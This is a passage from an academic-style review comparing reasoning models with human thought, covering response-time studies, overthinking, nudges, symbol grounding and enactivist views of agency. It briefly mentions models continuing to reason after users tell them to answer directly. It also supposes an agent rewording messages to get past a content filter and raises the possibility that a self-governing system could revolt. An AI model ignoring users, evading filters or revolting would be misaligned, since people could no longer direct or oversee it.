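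He gave 160 of these problems to seven reasoning models and to 120 people, each of whom answered 40. Longer texts take longer to read, so he removed the effect of length before calculating the correlations, and all seven were still positive. The models also tended to miss the problems people missed. People correctly answered 82.5 percent of the problems DeepSeek-R1 solved and 47.8 percent of those it missed, about the rate expected from guessing.

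Arthur also tested DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, after telling it to think step by step. Its correlation with human response time was 0.20, compared with 0.33 for R1, and the difference was not statistically significant. Hu and Wang attribute the match with people to reinforcement learning. They cite an earlier study in which models trained to imitate a reasoning model's traces matched human response times less well than the reasoning model did (0.34 against 0.64). Arthur's result suggests that an ordinary model told to write out steps may show some of the same pattern, though it doesn't refute Hu and Wang's explanation.

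Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, found a task where the pattern almost disappears. They used results from Italian speakers who had judged the meanings of invented words. In one experiment, participants saw a real word, such as *alcolismo* (alcoholism), and decided which of two invented words, such as *enfi* and *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. In another, participants saw an invented word and chose between two real ones. Each experiment had 50 items and 60 participants.

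The researchers calculated eight correlations between token counts and human response times, covering two models, two prompts and two experiments. Only one, at 0.28, was statistically significant. With eight tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce at least one such result about a third of the time. Fifty items are too few to rule out a weak relation, but the results don't support a general one.

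The difference may arise because people appear to pick up hints of meaning from parts of an invented word, while a model receives only the tokens that software cuts the word into. GPT-4o's software splits *mesetta* into "mes" and "etta", which preserves an Italian ending that means "small", but it cuts *silargloipe* into four fragments with no particular meaning. If models don't use the hints that make an item easy or hard for people, there is no reason to expect their traces to follow people's response times.

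| Problems | Models | Correlation with human response time |
|---|---|---|
| Seven kinds, average within each kind (de Varda and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 |
| Six of these kinds, each separately (Hu and Wang) | Two GPT-OSS models | 0.24 to 0.91 |
| ARC grids (Wang) | Five reasoning models | 0.16 to 0.30 |
| Everyday explanations (Arthur) | Seven reasoning models | 0.23 to 0.55 |
| Invented Italian words (Chen, Loca and colleagues) | DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini | −0.10 to 0.28 |

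The figures are not strictly comparable, because Arthur corrected for text length and Wang compared rankings. But they vary too much for 0.57, let alone 0.97, to show how closely reasoning models match people in general.

### What a shared cost says about mechanism

The third letter to *PNAS*, by Marin Dujmović, compared people and models to birds and cars to argue that two systems can behave in correlated ways without working alike. Suppose a person takes two seconds for each number in a sum, and a model writes 30 tokens for each. Sums of two, three and four numbers take the person 4, 6 and 8 seconds and the model 60, 90 and 120 tokens. The times and token counts are perfectly correlated only because both depend on how many numbers there are. The person might still add in columns while the model rounds the numbers and corrects the total afterwards.

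De Varda and colleagues accept this. They claim only that people and models both do more work on more demanding problems, and leave open which steps either takes. According to MIT News, they don't yet know whether models represent problems the way the brain does. They suspect that the models' real computation doesn't happen in language, since a trace can contain errors or nonsense and still end in the right answer.

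A correlation does rule out some accounts, such as one in which a model writes the same amount whatever the problem. Finer comparisons can rule out more. Hu and Wang checked whether the models wrote more for subtraction than for addition, for sums with carrying than for sums without, for three numbers than for two, and for two-digit numbers than for one-digit numbers. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the difference went in the same direction as in people. The 48 were 16 comparisons repeated at three effort settings, and since the settings hardly changed the arithmetic traces, the other 32 add little evidence.

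Carrying slowed people reliably when the sum was in digits but not when it was in words, and the traces of GPT-OSS-120B showed the same difference. This result is more interesting because a general tendency to write more for longer questions would not explain it. The evidence is still weak, because the smaller model did not show the pattern and other mechanisms might make carrying easier in words.

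Several of the critics had argued for stricter tests before this dispute. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, complain that researchers who compare neural networks with people rarely test their conclusions severely. *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) explains that a result that agrees with a claim is poor evidence for it if the test could hardly have shown the claim to be false. Almost any theory predicts that harder kinds of problem will require more work from both people and models, so the correlation of 0.97 was not a severe test of whether they share a mechanism. A better test would change something that should affect one proposed mechanism but not another. For example, if people and models both keep intermediate totals in a limited store, having to remember extra numbers should interfere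 with both, especially when there are many totals to keep.

### When more thinking does not help

If writing out steps is like deliberation, it should hurt models' performance on tasks where deliberation hurts people's. Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, tested this on tasks that people do worse when they put their thoughts into words, such as recognising a face or judging whether a string of letters follows a hidden pattern. Models also did worse on these tasks when they wrote out steps. The largest drop was 36.3 points, between GPT-4o answering directly and OpenAI's o1-preview. These are different models, so the gap may not come from the reasoning alone. On three other tasks where verbal thinking hurts people's performance, writing out steps left the models' performance unchanged or improved it. The resemblance therefore depends on why thinking hurts performance.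 For example, a person may run out of working memory on a task that a model can handle by rereading its own text.

On simple questions, the usual problem is that models write too much. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reasoning models can write tens or even hundreds of times as much as ordinary models on trivial problems and gain very little accuracy. Some keep reasoning after the user has told them to answer directly or has supplied the correct answer. Yet models often write too little on complex problems. The survey describes accuracy as first rising and then falling as responses get longer, and calls the excess "overthinking".

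Whether longer reasoning helps depends on the kind of problem as well as its difficulty. *MMR-Life* (2026) tested models on questions about several related photographs. Overall, each doubling of the reasoning's length raised scores by roughly the same amount. But allowing more reasoning did not improve scores on inductive questions, which ask for a general pattern behind particular cases. Models that do not normally reason before answering did worse on these questions when they wrote out steps.

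*To Think or Not To Think, that is The Question* (2026) looked at tasks that require working out what other people believe. Wrong answers clustered among extremely long responses, most clearly in the hardest of three tests. The researchers conclude that slow thinking can make reasoning collapse on complex tasks, but the clustering alone doesn't prove this, because a hard question can cause both a long response and a wrong answer. Wang avoided this problem by comparing successes and failures on the same question.

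More thinking can also change how a model understands the question. If someone says some of the guests have left, most listeners conclude that others are still there, although the sentence is literally true even if everyone has left. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) reports that thinking makes reasoning models take "some" and "or" more literally. In the main comparisons, the researchers changed only the number of thinking tokens, keeping the weights and template the same. They did not rely on GPT-OSS effort levels because changing the level also changes the model's instructions. Taking "some" literally is correct in a logic exercise but can be a misunderstanding in conversation, so more thinking can make an answer more logical but less like a person's.

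### Nudges

A nudge changes how options are presented without forbidding any of them, for example by selecting one in advance. Dual-process accounts often treat people's susceptibility to nudges as a sign of quick thinking, which suggests that models should resist nudges better when they reason more. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026), in *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, tested this on 14 models with a game that other researchers had already given to people. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. A table lists how many prizes of each kind are in each basket, but the numbers are hidden, and the player can spend points to reveal them one cell at a time.

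In one version, the game offers a default basket at the start. People chose that basket 88 percent of the time when it was the default, but would have chosen it only 51 percent of the time otherwise. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini accepted it every time. Stronger reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, did not differ significantly from people. O3 Mini is also a reasoning model, so training a model to reason is not enough to stop it from always accepting the default.

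Accepting the default was often sensible, because the game picked it by a simple rule that tends to find good baskets. With a default, people's average earnings rose from 161 to 175 points, and nearly all the models earned 175 to 179. Random suggestions showed a difference in decision-making that these similar earnings did not. People followed 35 percent of random suggestions at the start of the game, and their earnings hardly changed, while many models followed more of them and most earned less than people.

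Cherep and colleagues then varied the reasoning effort of three models. At minimal effort, GPT-5 accepted 99 percent of defaults and followed 64 percent of early suggestions. More reasoning lowered both figures, as expected if the models' reasoning resembles human deliberation. But at medium effort, all three models accepted the default less often than people did. For GPT-5 in the default game, low effort cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal effort, and medium effort more than 100 times as much.

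The effect also depended on the nudge. In a third version of the game, the designers made one row of the table cheaper to reveal, which could draw players to a row that mattered little. GPT-5 started with such a row less often as its effort increased, but Gemini 2.5 Pro did so more often at medium effort than at low. Since the row was cheaper, thinking longer about costs might have given a model more reason to choose it.

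## The view that understanding words needs contact with the world

A language model can solve the bat-and-ball puzzle without having encountered a bat or a ball. Some linguists, psychologists and computer scientists conclude that it doesn't understand the puzzle, whether it answers at once or after a long chain of thought. In their view, words have meaning through their connection to the world, and text alone can't supply that connection.

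### Learning Chinese from a dictionary

The argument is older than language models. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) asks how someone could learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Every definition leads only to more characters the reader doesn't know. Harnad thinks this would be hard but not hopeless for an adult who already speaks another language. Codebreakers have deciphered ancient languages in much this way, because they knew another language and had a good idea of what people write about. Harnad thinks the task is impossible for someone who has no language yet.

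He was criticizing programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, based only on the symbols' shapes. Such a program might turn "x is a mare" into "x is a female horse" without being able to tell a horse from a stone. People can interpret the result, but they can also interpret the words in a book, and nobody thinks the book understands those words. The *symbol grounding problem* is how a system's symbols could mean something independently of what people read into them.

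Harnad took this up from the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined himself following rules for answering questions written in Chinese. He would give perfect answers without knowing any Chinese, so he concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't understand Chinese either. Harnad was more hopeful and proposed building meaning up from the senses. A system would first keep copies of what reaches its sensors, which would let it judge how similar two horses look. It would then learn which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name "horse" to whatever has them. It could combine such names into descriptions, so a system that recognises horses and stripes could learn "zebra" from a sentence. Harnad expected neural networks to learn the distinguishing features.

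On this proposal, most words don't need their own contact with the world. If a dictionary defines "large" as "big" and "big" as "large", a reader who has learned one of them in some other way can learn the other from its definition. Circular definitions don't stop her from learning new words as long as each circle contains at least one word she already understands. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) uses the mathematics of networks to examine how small that starting vocabulary could be.

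A language model computes with vectors, or lists of numbers, instead of symbols, so it isn't a symbol system in Harnad's sense. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that these vectors aren't arbitrary the way the shape of a Chinese character is. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, so "horse" is closer to "donkey" than to "Tuesday". But if the model learned only from text, the vector for "horse" still depends only on other words. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore think Harnad's question arises again for vectors.

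### The octopus

The best-known version of the argument aimed at language models comes from the linguists Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across:

M ⊆ E × I.

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. Understanding an expression means working out i from e. For "Open the window!", i is the wish that the listener open a particular window. The dictionary sense of the words is often not enough to work out i. For example, a photographer who asks someone to "do a Napoleon" wants him to put a hand inside his coat. But Bender and Koller hold that even the dictionary sense connects words to something outside language.

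They then tell a story to show that a learner can't recover M from expressions alone.

1. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable.
2. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at statistics but knows no English and has never seen the islands.
3. After listening for long enough, it can predict very accurately how B will reply to A.
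4. It cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place. Small talk goes well, because the replies only have to be friendly and consistent.
5. A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out. The octopus doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends the sort of praise B used to send. A is satisfied, but only because she assumes that whoever wrote the reply meant something by it.
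6. A bear attacks A. She has some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus has nothing useful to say.

Bender and Koller tried the last request on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears, so the story is a poor guide to what models can write, at least on subjects that many people have written about. Bender and Koller considered whether a model with enough text could keep up the pretence. They expected it to fail eventually, because people always have new things to say and no model can memorise a reply to each of them. But models can answer newly written puzzles, so they don't need to memorise replies. That leaves the claim that the octopus hasn't learned M, however good its replies are.

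Bender and Koller's second example is the programming language Java. They define a program's meaning as the function that takes its inputs to its outputs. They argue that a model could read all the Java code on the internet and still be unable to run a program, because the code doesn't show what happens when a computer executes it. Colleagues objected that programmers publish tests with their code, which specify the output each input should produce. Bender and Koller accepted this but classed the tests as partial grounding, not as pure form.

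That concession matters more now than in 2020. DeepSeek trained R1 using test cases, which the Java example leaves out. Bender and Koller define a language model as a system trained only to predict text, but most commercial models have also learned from people's judgements of their answers, and many from images. The argument may still apply to most of what such a model has learned, but it no longer shows that the model had only text to learn from.

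### A ladder from text to company

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) arranges the possible sources of experience in five levels, called World Scopes. The lowest is a limited collection of texts, and the next is the text of the whole internet, where most language research stood at the time. The other three are perception, embodiment and social interaction, in that order. Embodiment here has its weak sense, which includes robots. Enactive accounts of language require more than this, because they tie meaning to the activity of a living body.

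Bisk and colleagues compare the internet to a radio and argue that nobody can learn a language from the radio. Bender and Koller cite evidence from children that supports this view. Dutch children who choose to watch German television don't learn German from it. Babies in English-speaking homes learned to tell certain Mandarin sounds apart after a few short sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from recordings. Toddlers learned the name of an object from someone who was paying attention to it with them, but not from a voice behind a screen.

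Television shows pictures as well as words, so these findings give little support to the view that a language model mainly needs a camera. They better support the view that a learner and a speaker need to attend to the same thing, each knowing that the other does. The findings may not apply to machines, however, because a toddler hears a tiny fraction of the amount of language that a model reads, and a method that fails with so little might succeed with thousands of times more.

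### Replies to the argument

The argument has three premises. Understanding a word means connecting it to something outside language. Only sensing, acting or sharing a situation with other speakers can create that connection. A model that learns from text does none of these things. Critics have disputed the first two premises.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, deny that meaning consists in a connection to things outside language. "Justice" has no object that anyone could point to, and people easily understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. Even a postage stamp is hard to define by pointing, because stamps could be made of glass, be too small to see, or exist only as a record on a website. According to Piantadosi and Hill, a stamp is roughly something people pay for and attach to a letter to get the letter delivered.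 The concept gets its content from its relations to the concepts of payment, letter and delivery. When credit cards changed how people pay, everyone knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

Philosophers call this *conceptual role theory*. Piantadosi and Hill add that text is a plausible place to find conceptual roles, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. An astronomer can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements, since gravity produced them, and a network might likewise work back from sentences to the concepts behind them. They cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins and often places the parts of a protein correctly around a zinc ion, although its data contained no zinc ions. Determining whether a language model has acquired the right relations therefore requires examining its internal states, because its architecture and training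 data aren't enough to settle the question.

Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one part of a word's role, important for some words and not for others. They can therefore say that the octopus grasps some of what "coconut" means but lacks the rest, such as what a coconut looks like. Their opponents would call the part it grasps a by-product of meaning.

Any account based on relations alone faces a difficulty, because different things can stand in the same relations. A learner might know that left is the opposite of right, that most people write with the right hand and that the heart is slightly to the left, and still not know which side is which. If someone swapped "left" and "right" in every text ever written, the pattern of relations would be the same. The learner would need at least one point of contact with the world, such as a person raising her left hand. But one might be enough,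 just as one grounded word can make a whole circle of definitions understandable.

Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that reference matters but deny that it requires senses or a body. They distinguish five things that people call grounding. A representation may be about something in the world, tied to perception and action, or related to other words. Two speakers may share an understanding of what they are discussing, and a claim may rest on a source of information. The argument concerns only the first, which they call referential grounding.

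Coelho Mollo and Millière base their positive case on theories in which an internal state refers to something because of its causal history and its function. For example, the height of Mount Everest led surveyors to write down a number, other people copied the number into books and websites, and those texts changed a model's weights. This gives the model an indirect causal link to the mountain, through people. A causal link isn't enough for reference, because the weights are also causally linked to the copyists' typing errors. The internal state must also have the function of tracking the mountain's height. A heart has the function of pumping blood because evolution preserved hearts for pumping it. Similarly, if people prefer true answers and training strengthens whatever produces them, the state behind those answers may acquire the function of tracking the facts. Coelho Mollo and Millière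 therefore think that models trained on human feedback are the best candidates for reference.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also hold that adding images or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model's states to be about the world. An image reaches the network as numbers, just as text does, and training a network to match pictures with captions may teach it only how the two kinds of data go together. Their argument depends on what human feedback rewards. If raters prefer answers that sound right, the function of the model's states may become tracking what raters believe, which matches the facts about Mount Everest but not about every subject. They claim only that a model's states can be about the world, and leave open whether the model understands anything.

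In 2023, the philosopher David Chalmers questioned the broader assumption that a thinker needs senses at all. If a being without senses could still think, for instance about numbers, the lack of senses would not by itself prove that a language model can't think. This argument doesn't show that language models do think, and it does little to show that they could understand words such as "coconut", which are about things people see and touch.

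*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* answers the appeals to conceptual roles and outside connections by arguing that words need the right intentions behind them to have meaning. A person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms, because she means to use the word as other people do. The paper denies that such deference can replace intentions in a language model, and argues that a model can't plausibly have the right ones. It accepts that people can gain true beliefs and even knowledge from a model's outputs. Piantadosi and Hill think models probably do some implicit planning of what they will say. Lindsey and colleagues later found such planning when Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared its rhyme, but planning to end a line with "rabbit" is very different from wanting to tell somebody something.

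### Colour and space in text

The philosophical positions leave open how much of the world a learner can recover from text, but researchers can measure it. Early tests used colour charts based on human vision, in which orange lies between red and yellow and far from blue. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared such a chart with the internal vectors of language models, and Piantadosi and Hill report that a model trained on text recovered important parts of the arrangement. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick then found that after a few examples linking words to the real arrangement, models could align their own structure with it. One would expect this if the models had already learned the relations from text and lacked only a link to the world.

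Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported similar results for space in work published in 2024. They trained probes that could estimate, from a language model's internal activity, where places are and when events happened. The text people write about Paris and Lyon evidently contains clues to how far apart they are. These findings count heavily against the idea that text contains only patterns among words. They don't refute Bender and Koller, who can say that a map inside the model is still not connected to any city.

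*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people blind from birth understood and used colour concepts much as sighted people do. They must have learned a good deal of this from language. But they also have touch, hearing and a body, and they learned to talk among people who could see the things being discussed. On the ladder, they lack part of one level and have everything above it, while a text-only model has nothing above the second level.

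### What models know about flowers

Colour is one feature among many, so Xu and colleagues compared models and people on 18 features of about 4,400 English words. Seven are not directly about the senses, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to picture a word is. Six are sensory and measure how far people experience the thing through sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell or sensations inside the body. Five are motor and measure how far people experience it through actions of the hand, foot, mouth, torso or head.

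The human ratings came from two existing collections, one with 829 participants and one with 3,500. Xu and colleagues gave the same instructions, with one phrase changed, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini, and ran each model four times. When asked how strongly they experienced a flower by smelling it, the models kept answering that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly human beings experience it. Unlike the participants, the models were therefore rating other people's experience.

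For each feature, the researchers calculated how well one person's ratings matched another's and how well a model's ratings matched a person's. They then counted the cases with no credible evidence that the model matched people less well than people matched each other.

| Kind of feature | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not directly sensory | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
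| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The models did best on features that people often put into words. Someone who writes about a flower is likely to mention that it is lovely, but unlikely to describe what her fingers do when she picks it. Xu and colleagues suggest this as one reason the motor ratings were worst. Another is that motor knowledge may depend more on the experience of moving.

GPT-4's results are less impressive than they look. People's ratings differ a lot, so a model that gives roughly the average rating will often match a person better than another person does. On touch and sight, GPT-4 matched individuals slightly better than they matched each other, but this can't mean that it knows more about touch than they do.

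Ratings of one feature at a time might also miss how concepts hang together, so Xu and colleagues treated each word's ratings as a point in space and measured the distance between words. For two features the distance is

d(x, y) = √((x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)²).

Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 5, pasta gets 3 for smell and 5 for taste, noodles get 3 and 4, and roses get 4 and 0. Pasta is then 1 away from noodles and about 5.1 away from roses. The researchers calculated such distances using all the features of each kind, and compared those from the models' ratings with those from people's. The match was again closest for features that aren't directly sensory. For the two OpenAI models, it was only slightly weaker for sensory features but much weaker for motor ones. For the two Google models, it was far weaker for both.

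### What images added

GPT-4 and Gemini had learned from images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had learned from text alone. If images helped, the newer models should have gained most on features connected with sight, and Xu and colleagues found that they did. The strength of a feature's connection with sight, measured from human ratings, accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. The correlation with people's ratings of concreteness rose from 0.71 in GPT-3.5 to 0.93 in GPT-4, while the correlation for pleasantness, which has less to do with sight, rose only from 0.90 to 0.93. The newer models also improved on touch, presumably because people can often touch what they can see.

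The comparison can't isolate the effect of images, because each pair of models also differed in other ways that the companies haven't disclosed. Two observations make it doubtful that images were decisive. Xu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3, which handles only text, performed about as well as GPT-4. *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, which accepts images. Before any further training, its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, the worst of all eleven sensory and motor features.

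Wu and colleagues studied whether a model could acquire the missing knowledge without sensors. They trained GPT-4o-mini on people's sensory and motor ratings of English words and tested it on 1,572 concepts. When they compared distances between words as Xu and colleagues had done, the match with people rose from 0.192 to 0.724. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached 0.577 on the English words, so the model hadn't just memorised numbers for particular words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the match for motor features also rose, from 0.105 to 0.345.

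This success complicates both sides' arguments. Training on ratings of 2,358 words achieved what training on far more text had not, without a camera or a hand, so a body isn't the only way to get this knowledge into a machine. But the ratings came from people with bodies who were reporting what they felt. In Bender and Koller's terms, the training data contained grounding that other people had done. It is also unclear how much the training changed what the model knows about objects. When Wu and colleagues trained a version on questions and answers about the senses instead of ratings, its ratings hardly improved. Training on ratings may therefore have worked at least partly by teaching the model to use a rating scale as people do.

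### Knowing and bringing to mind

In a rating task, models are given a feature and respond with a number. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested what models bring up without being told which features matter. The study used abstract words, which Piantadosi and Hill cite as a problem for theories based on reference. Defenders of grounding answer that people connect abstract words to situations and feelings. The word "art", for example, may bring to mind a painting, a concert or a feeling of awe.

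Chlapanis and colleagues gave 21 models 293 abstract nouns and asked for four properties or situations that each noun brought to mind. Another language model sorted the answers into four categories: sensory and motor, internal states and emotions, social, and associations with other words. The researchers checked the sorting by hand for three of the models and got nearly the same results. They then tested whether the words that drew many answers in a given category from people also drew many from each model.

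| Task | Best model's correlation with people | Estimated correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| Listing properties of 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Listing properties of 236 other abstract words | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rating 751 nouns on 14 features | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The models, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, listed more verbal associations than people did and fewer emotions and internal states. Larger models were closer to people when giving ratings, but not when listing properties. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled people. The people in the first study answered in German, while the models got English translations. This may have lowered that correlation, but the study with different words found almost the same gap.

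So the models seem to have more of this knowledge than they use unprompted. Chlapanis and colleagues also found features inside Google's Gemma models that tracked categories such as "social" and "sensorimotor", and strengthening these features made the models list more properties of the corresponding kind. A plausible reason for the gap is that a person asked about art draws on her own memories, whereas a model draws on how people write about art. But companies also train chatbots to give informative, rather impersonal answers, which alone could make them mention awe less often, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

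### What the tests can decide

The tests support two claims that earlier arguments often failed to separate. First, text contains far more information about the world than the dictionary example suggests, including the arrangement of colours and the location of cities. Second, models trained mainly on text capture what people feel and do with their bodies less accurately than what people find pleasant or exciting. The size of this gap depends on the model and the task, and extra training on human ratings can reduce it.

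The ratings don't settle whether a model means anything by "flower", because the theories disagree about what the ratings are evidence of. For Piantadosi and Hill, meaning comes in degrees. A model has more of it when the relations among its concepts are more like those among people's, and weak motor ratings show which part is missing. For Bender and Koller, even perfect ratings would not show that a model means anything, since a system can learn to predict ratings like any other string of symbols. For Coelho Mollo and Millière, showing that it does takes evidence about how the model's internal states came about and what training selected them for. On their account, a model might refer to roses while being wrong about how they smell, as a person with no sense of smell can.

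## The view that only a living or self-maintaining body can act for itself

Enactivists, who explain the mind through the activity of living bodies, hold that a system acts for itself only if its continued existence depends on what it does. A language model might refer to roses and still have nothing to gain or lose by mentioning them. Enactivists consider this more basic than its lack of a camera or a hand. The biologist Francisco Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo developed the argument, which begins with a single cell.

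### How a cell comes to have needs

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how a cell makes itself through three activities that depend on one another. Metabolism produces proteins, fats and other large molecules. The proteins fold into working shapes only if the fluid inside the cell has the right composition. The membrane maintains that composition by controlling what enters and leaves, and it is made of molecules that metabolism produced. Varela and Humberto Maturana called this kind of self-production *autopoiesis*.

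A cell uses part of its energy to build the enzymes and membranes that direct how it uses energy later. It has to keep doing this because its parts keep breaking down. A candle flame also has to keep burning to last, but it doesn't make its own wick. Di Paolo calls the cell's condition *precariousness*. *Large Models of What?* (Birhane and McGann, 2024) explains that the processes making up a self-producing network tend to bring the network to an end, and the organisation of the whole counteracts them.

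Enactivists conclude that a living thing has a standpoint. A bacterium that finds no sugar can't replace its parts and eventually falls apart, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad, whatever anyone else thinks. Nothing goes wrong for a stone, by contrast, when somebody splits it in two.

A critic can accept this biology and still object to the word "good". Dry wood keeps a fire going, but few people would say it is good for the fire. An enactivist can answer that a bacterium, unlike a fire, adjusts its behaviour to the difference between sugar and poison, swimming towards higher concentrations of one and away from the other. This explains why people say bacteria have needs, but it doesn't prove that needs are more than conditions for survival.

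### Three conditions for agency

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) turned the argument into a definition. It defines an agent as an autonomous organisation that regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and helps to sustain itself by doing so. An agent must meet three conditions.

1. *Individuality*: the system produces or sustains itself and so separates itself from its surroundings. A bacterium makes its own membrane.
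2. *Normativity*: the standard of success comes from what the system needs in order to persist. Sugar helps a bacterium rebuild itself, and some chemicals destroy its membrane.
3. *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is the source of its behaviour. A bacterium uses its own energy to swim up a sugar gradient. If a current carried it to the same place, it would benefit equally but would not have acted.

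A hospital patient shows why the third condition is separate. When a nurse feeds him, this meets his needs, but the nurse is the one who acts.

Barandiaran and colleagues say that the organisation they define is "not restricted to living organisms". A machine could therefore be an agent, but even a robot with a camera and a gripper would not qualify if technicians maintained it and chose its tasks.

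### Language models and the three conditions

*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies the conditions to ChatGPT and similar systems. The first condition they fail is individuality, since people build, power and repair the computers, and nothing a model writes helps to produce the model. It is also hard to say what the individual would be, because the text changes with every token, the network only transforms its input, and the hardware runs a language model as it would any other program.

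Barandiaran and Almendros argue that language models do not meet the normativity requirement, because developers choose what training rewards and a model in use comes to no harm when it answers badly. They add that a model never realises its mistake unless someone prompts it to look. Reasoning models have weakened that observation, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to write "wait" and recheck a step without being prompted, but such a model would still come to no harm if it missed the error.

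One might object that a bacterium didn't choose its standard either, since natural selection shaped what it swims towards, much as training shaped what a model writes. Enactivists reply that the two still differ in what their activity does for them now. The sugar a bacterium absorbs becomes part of it and keeps it going, whereas a correct answer does nothing to sustain the network that produced it.

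Language models partly meet the third condition. A model responds to a prompt and then stops, so the user starts and steers the exchange. Barandiaran and Almendros say that a model has no internal state. That is too strong, because Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared the rhyme "rabbit" before writing the line and used the result in later passes. They do accept that the text a model writes affects what it does later.

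Language agents have more of this influence. Besides memory and tools, engineers may give them written plans, checks on earlier output and other models to work with. Barandiaran and Almendros compare a model without these additions to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and directs himself with notes and photographs. An agent that repairs a website decides which log to open next, so more of its behaviour originates in the agent than in the user. But the agent's continued existence doesn't depend on whether the website recovers, so even with better tools it doesn't meet the first two conditions.

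Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model is an "interlocutor automaton", a machine that can hold a conversation, or a "library-that-talks". People wrote the training texts for reasons, so the model's output has the structure of purposeful speech, and further training keeps it within limits that people find acceptable. The model can therefore perform a task such as summarising a report, which would be an action if a person did it. Barandiaran and Almendros don't think the lack of agency makes models harmless or unimpressive, and they suggest it may even be a safety feature, since a system that created its own norms could also revolt.

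### Jaeger's case against all programs

Jaeger extends the conclusion to any program on an ordinary computer, however large. Engineers separate software from hardware so that one machine can run many programs. In a cell, the two produce each other. DNA specifies the enzymes that read and copy DNA, and those enzymes work only after folding in conditions the whole cell maintains. Putting a program into a robot doesn't remove the separation, because engineers still supply the sensors and motors, while an animal grows its own.

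Researchers have known since John von Neumann's work on self-copying patterns that a program can simulate self-production. Jaeger replies that the simulating program spends no energy on its own persistence. Someone can store, erase and reload it without affecting how it works. He also cites, but doesn't set out, mathematical arguments from the biologist Robert Rosen and others that every simulation of an organism must be incomplete.

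The point about storage can't settle the matter alone, since laboratories freeze bacteria and revive them years later. The better contrast is that an active bacterium has to keep rebuilding itself, while a running program doesn't.

Jaeger argues that programs exist in a "small world", where every problem has a precise definition, while organisms face a "large world" of scarce and misleading information. He therefore expects programs to fail at ambiguous problems and common sense. Barandiaran and Almendros share his view of agency but report that language models explain jokes and translate with attention to context, so a system can evidently handle a good deal of ambiguity without having needs. Jaeger also includes setting one's own goals in his definition of general intelligence. By that definition, a system without agency could never be generally intelligent, even if it did every job as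 well as a person.

### Speaking when something is at stake

Birhane and McGann apply the argument to language. They think people who claim that models have a command of language assume that a language is a complete thing and that data can capture it. Enactivists speak instead of "languaging", an activity that includes gestures, pauses and things left unsaid. In their view, a record of that activity, however large, is not the activity itself.

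They name three features of human languaging that models lack.

- *Embodiment*: bodily life gives people reasons to talk, and shared experience helps them when words fail.
- *Participation*: speakers work out meanings together and repair misunderstandings. One study they cite found a request for clarification every 84 seconds on average in ordinary conversation.
- *Precarity*: a speaker can lose a friend, a job or a reputation. Birhane and McGann use this word for social vulnerability, which overlaps with Di Paolo's precariousness.

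Birhane and McGann's test case is "algospeak", the code words people use to get past automatic filters on social media. When a platform suppresses posts about death, users with something urgent to say write "unalive" instead of "dead", and their community understands the new word from experience. They expect that a model might swap words if prompted, but would be unlikely to do so because it needed to continue the conversation. If models had such needs, they argue, models would already be steering conversations towards what they "want" to talk about.

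The example explains the theory better than it tests it. A language agent whose messages were repeatedly blocked by a filter might try another word to finish an assigned task, and an observer who saw only the new word couldn't tell whether anything was at stake for the agent. Counting clarifying questions is no better a test, because developers could train a model to ask more of them. The claim that nothing happens to a model as a result of what it writes would still hold after such changes, but engineers can also try to build models that are affected by what they write.

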